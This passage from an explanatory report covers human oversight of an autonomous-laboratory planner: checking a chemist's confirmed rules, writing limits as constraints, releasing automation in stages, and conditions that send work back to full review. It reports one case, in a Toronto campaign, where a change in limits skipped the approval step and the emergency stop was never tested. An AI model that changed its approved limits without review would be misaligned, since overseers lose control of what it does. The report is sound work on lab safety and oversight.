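Step 3 matters because a short rule can leave out something the classifier has learned. If the classifier has also learned the cap rule, the short rule would wrongly allow the roughly 4% of the range that only the cap rule forbids.

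People may also confirm a sentence because it sounds reasonable. The team can catch this by showing the chemist another version with one wrong number, such as 70% instead of 60%. If she confirms both, she hasn't checked either properly. Until she confirms a rule, the planner should keep sending her every proposal.

The software also needs the rule in a form that it can check. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, writes each limit as a function that must not be above zero, and requires every limit to hold. For a temperature T in °C and a fill level F in per cent, the vial rule becomes

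min(T − 110, F − 60) ≤ 0

The smaller of T − 110 and F − 60 is above zero only when the vial is both too hot and too full. Writing T − 110 ≤ 0 and F − 60 ≤ 0 as separate limits would forbid every vial that is too hot or too full, which is 57.5% of the range instead of 12%.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that checks limits of this kind, such as container capacity and which chemicals must not come into contact, in a simulated copy of the laboratory before each run. The system also produces a readable reconstruction of every run for scientists to inspect.

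### Releasing the rule in stages

| Stage | What the rule does | What the chemist does | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Predicts her answer, which she sees only after she has given it | Reviews every proposal | She has confirmed the rule |
| Automatic refusal | Blocks the vials it forbids | Reviews every other proposal | Few false prohibitions in a random sample |
| Automatic permission far from the edge | Also allows vials well inside the allowed region | Reviews the vials near the edge and a random sample of permissions | A clean sample of permissions from that region, a physical check of the cause, and a successful test of the emergency stop |

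The planner is allowed to refuse experiments automatically before it is allowed to approve them automatically, because a wrong refusal only delays a good experiment. The planner's confidence does not justify moving to the next stage. COBOL queries the expert less often as its model of the expert becomes more certain, whether or not anyone has tested that model.

Suppose the final stage covers vials that are below 95 °C or less than 50% full, which leaves a margin around the forbidden block. These vials make up 78% of the planner's range. The rule rejects another 12%, and the chemist reviews the remaining 10%. She may still see far more than 10% of the proposals, because a planner searching for the best yield often proposes vials near the edge of the forbidden block.

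*Safe-SDL* describes six levels of autonomy. A system moves from constant human monitoring to working alone within strict limits after "typically hundreds" of successful operations without an incident. If an incident occurs or the system breaks a limit, it automatically drops to a lower level and can advance again only after people have found the cause and verified the fix.

By the rule of three, 300 operations without an incident would put the incident rate below about 1%, but only if later operations resemble the earlier ones. Later operations may differ because people were watching the earlier ones and could step in. An operation may also break a limit and avoid an incident by luck, as when an overfull vial does not break.

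The Toronto team's campaign shows how one approval can replace approval of every step. A researcher approved limits on the instrument method, the wells and the number of injections, then let the agent work within them. During 465 tool calls, the software checks blocked or deferred 12 requests, mostly for practical reasons such as a full queue. The longest period without a message from the researcher was almost eight and a half hours.

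The campaign also exposed two weaknesses. The interface offered no way to change approved limits, so when the researcher wanted to raise the number of injections from 20 to 30, the change went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The team also never used the emergency stop during the campaign or tested a condition that would pause the work for human review.

A learned rule could change without approval even more easily, because software may refit it after every new label. A refit that forbids more vials can take effect at once, but one that allows more should wait until the chemist confirms it.

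Several events should bring her back to reviewing every proposal:

- a burst vial, a leak or a near miss
- a false permission in the random sample
- a pressure or temperature clearly different from the prediction
- a new solvent, vial type, oven or reviewer
- an expired review date.

A vial outside the range her answers covered should always go to her. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* gives similar stop conditions for laboratory automation, including drift and conditions unlike those tested. Random checks alone would be too slow. If 1% of permissions became hazardous and the chemist checked one in 20 of all permissions, she would see a hazardous one only about once every 2,000 permissions.

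Standards for autonomous laboratories are still at an early stage, and none of the descriptions cited here gives an error rate at which human approval may stop. *北京市发布自主实验室标准框架* (沈, 2026) reports that Beijing published a framework in August 2026 with a safety layer for blocking risks and for grading and recording incidents. *减少重复开发和建设成本，我国启动自主实验室标准体系研制工作* (李, 2026) reports that China's national standards institute released a wider plan in October, and that no complete, unified set of standards yet existed internationally. NIST's *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem* describes similar work in the United States.

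Existing workplace rules still apply. In the United States, a laboratory's written safety plan must state which procedures need prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee, according to *laboratory safety chemical hygiene plan*, a fact sheet from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. If heating sealed vials is one of those procedures, the team must agree with whoever is responsible for the plan on whether software may start a run that nobody has reviewed.

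Some laboratories may never want to go beyond automatic refusal. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) calls full autonomy an "unacceptable operational risk" for national facilities that many research groups share. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues expect continued human oversight to be the most practical near-term approach for bioprocess laboratories. Automatic refusal already spares the chemist from repeatedly vetoing the same kind of vial, and it does not require 300 clean permissions first.
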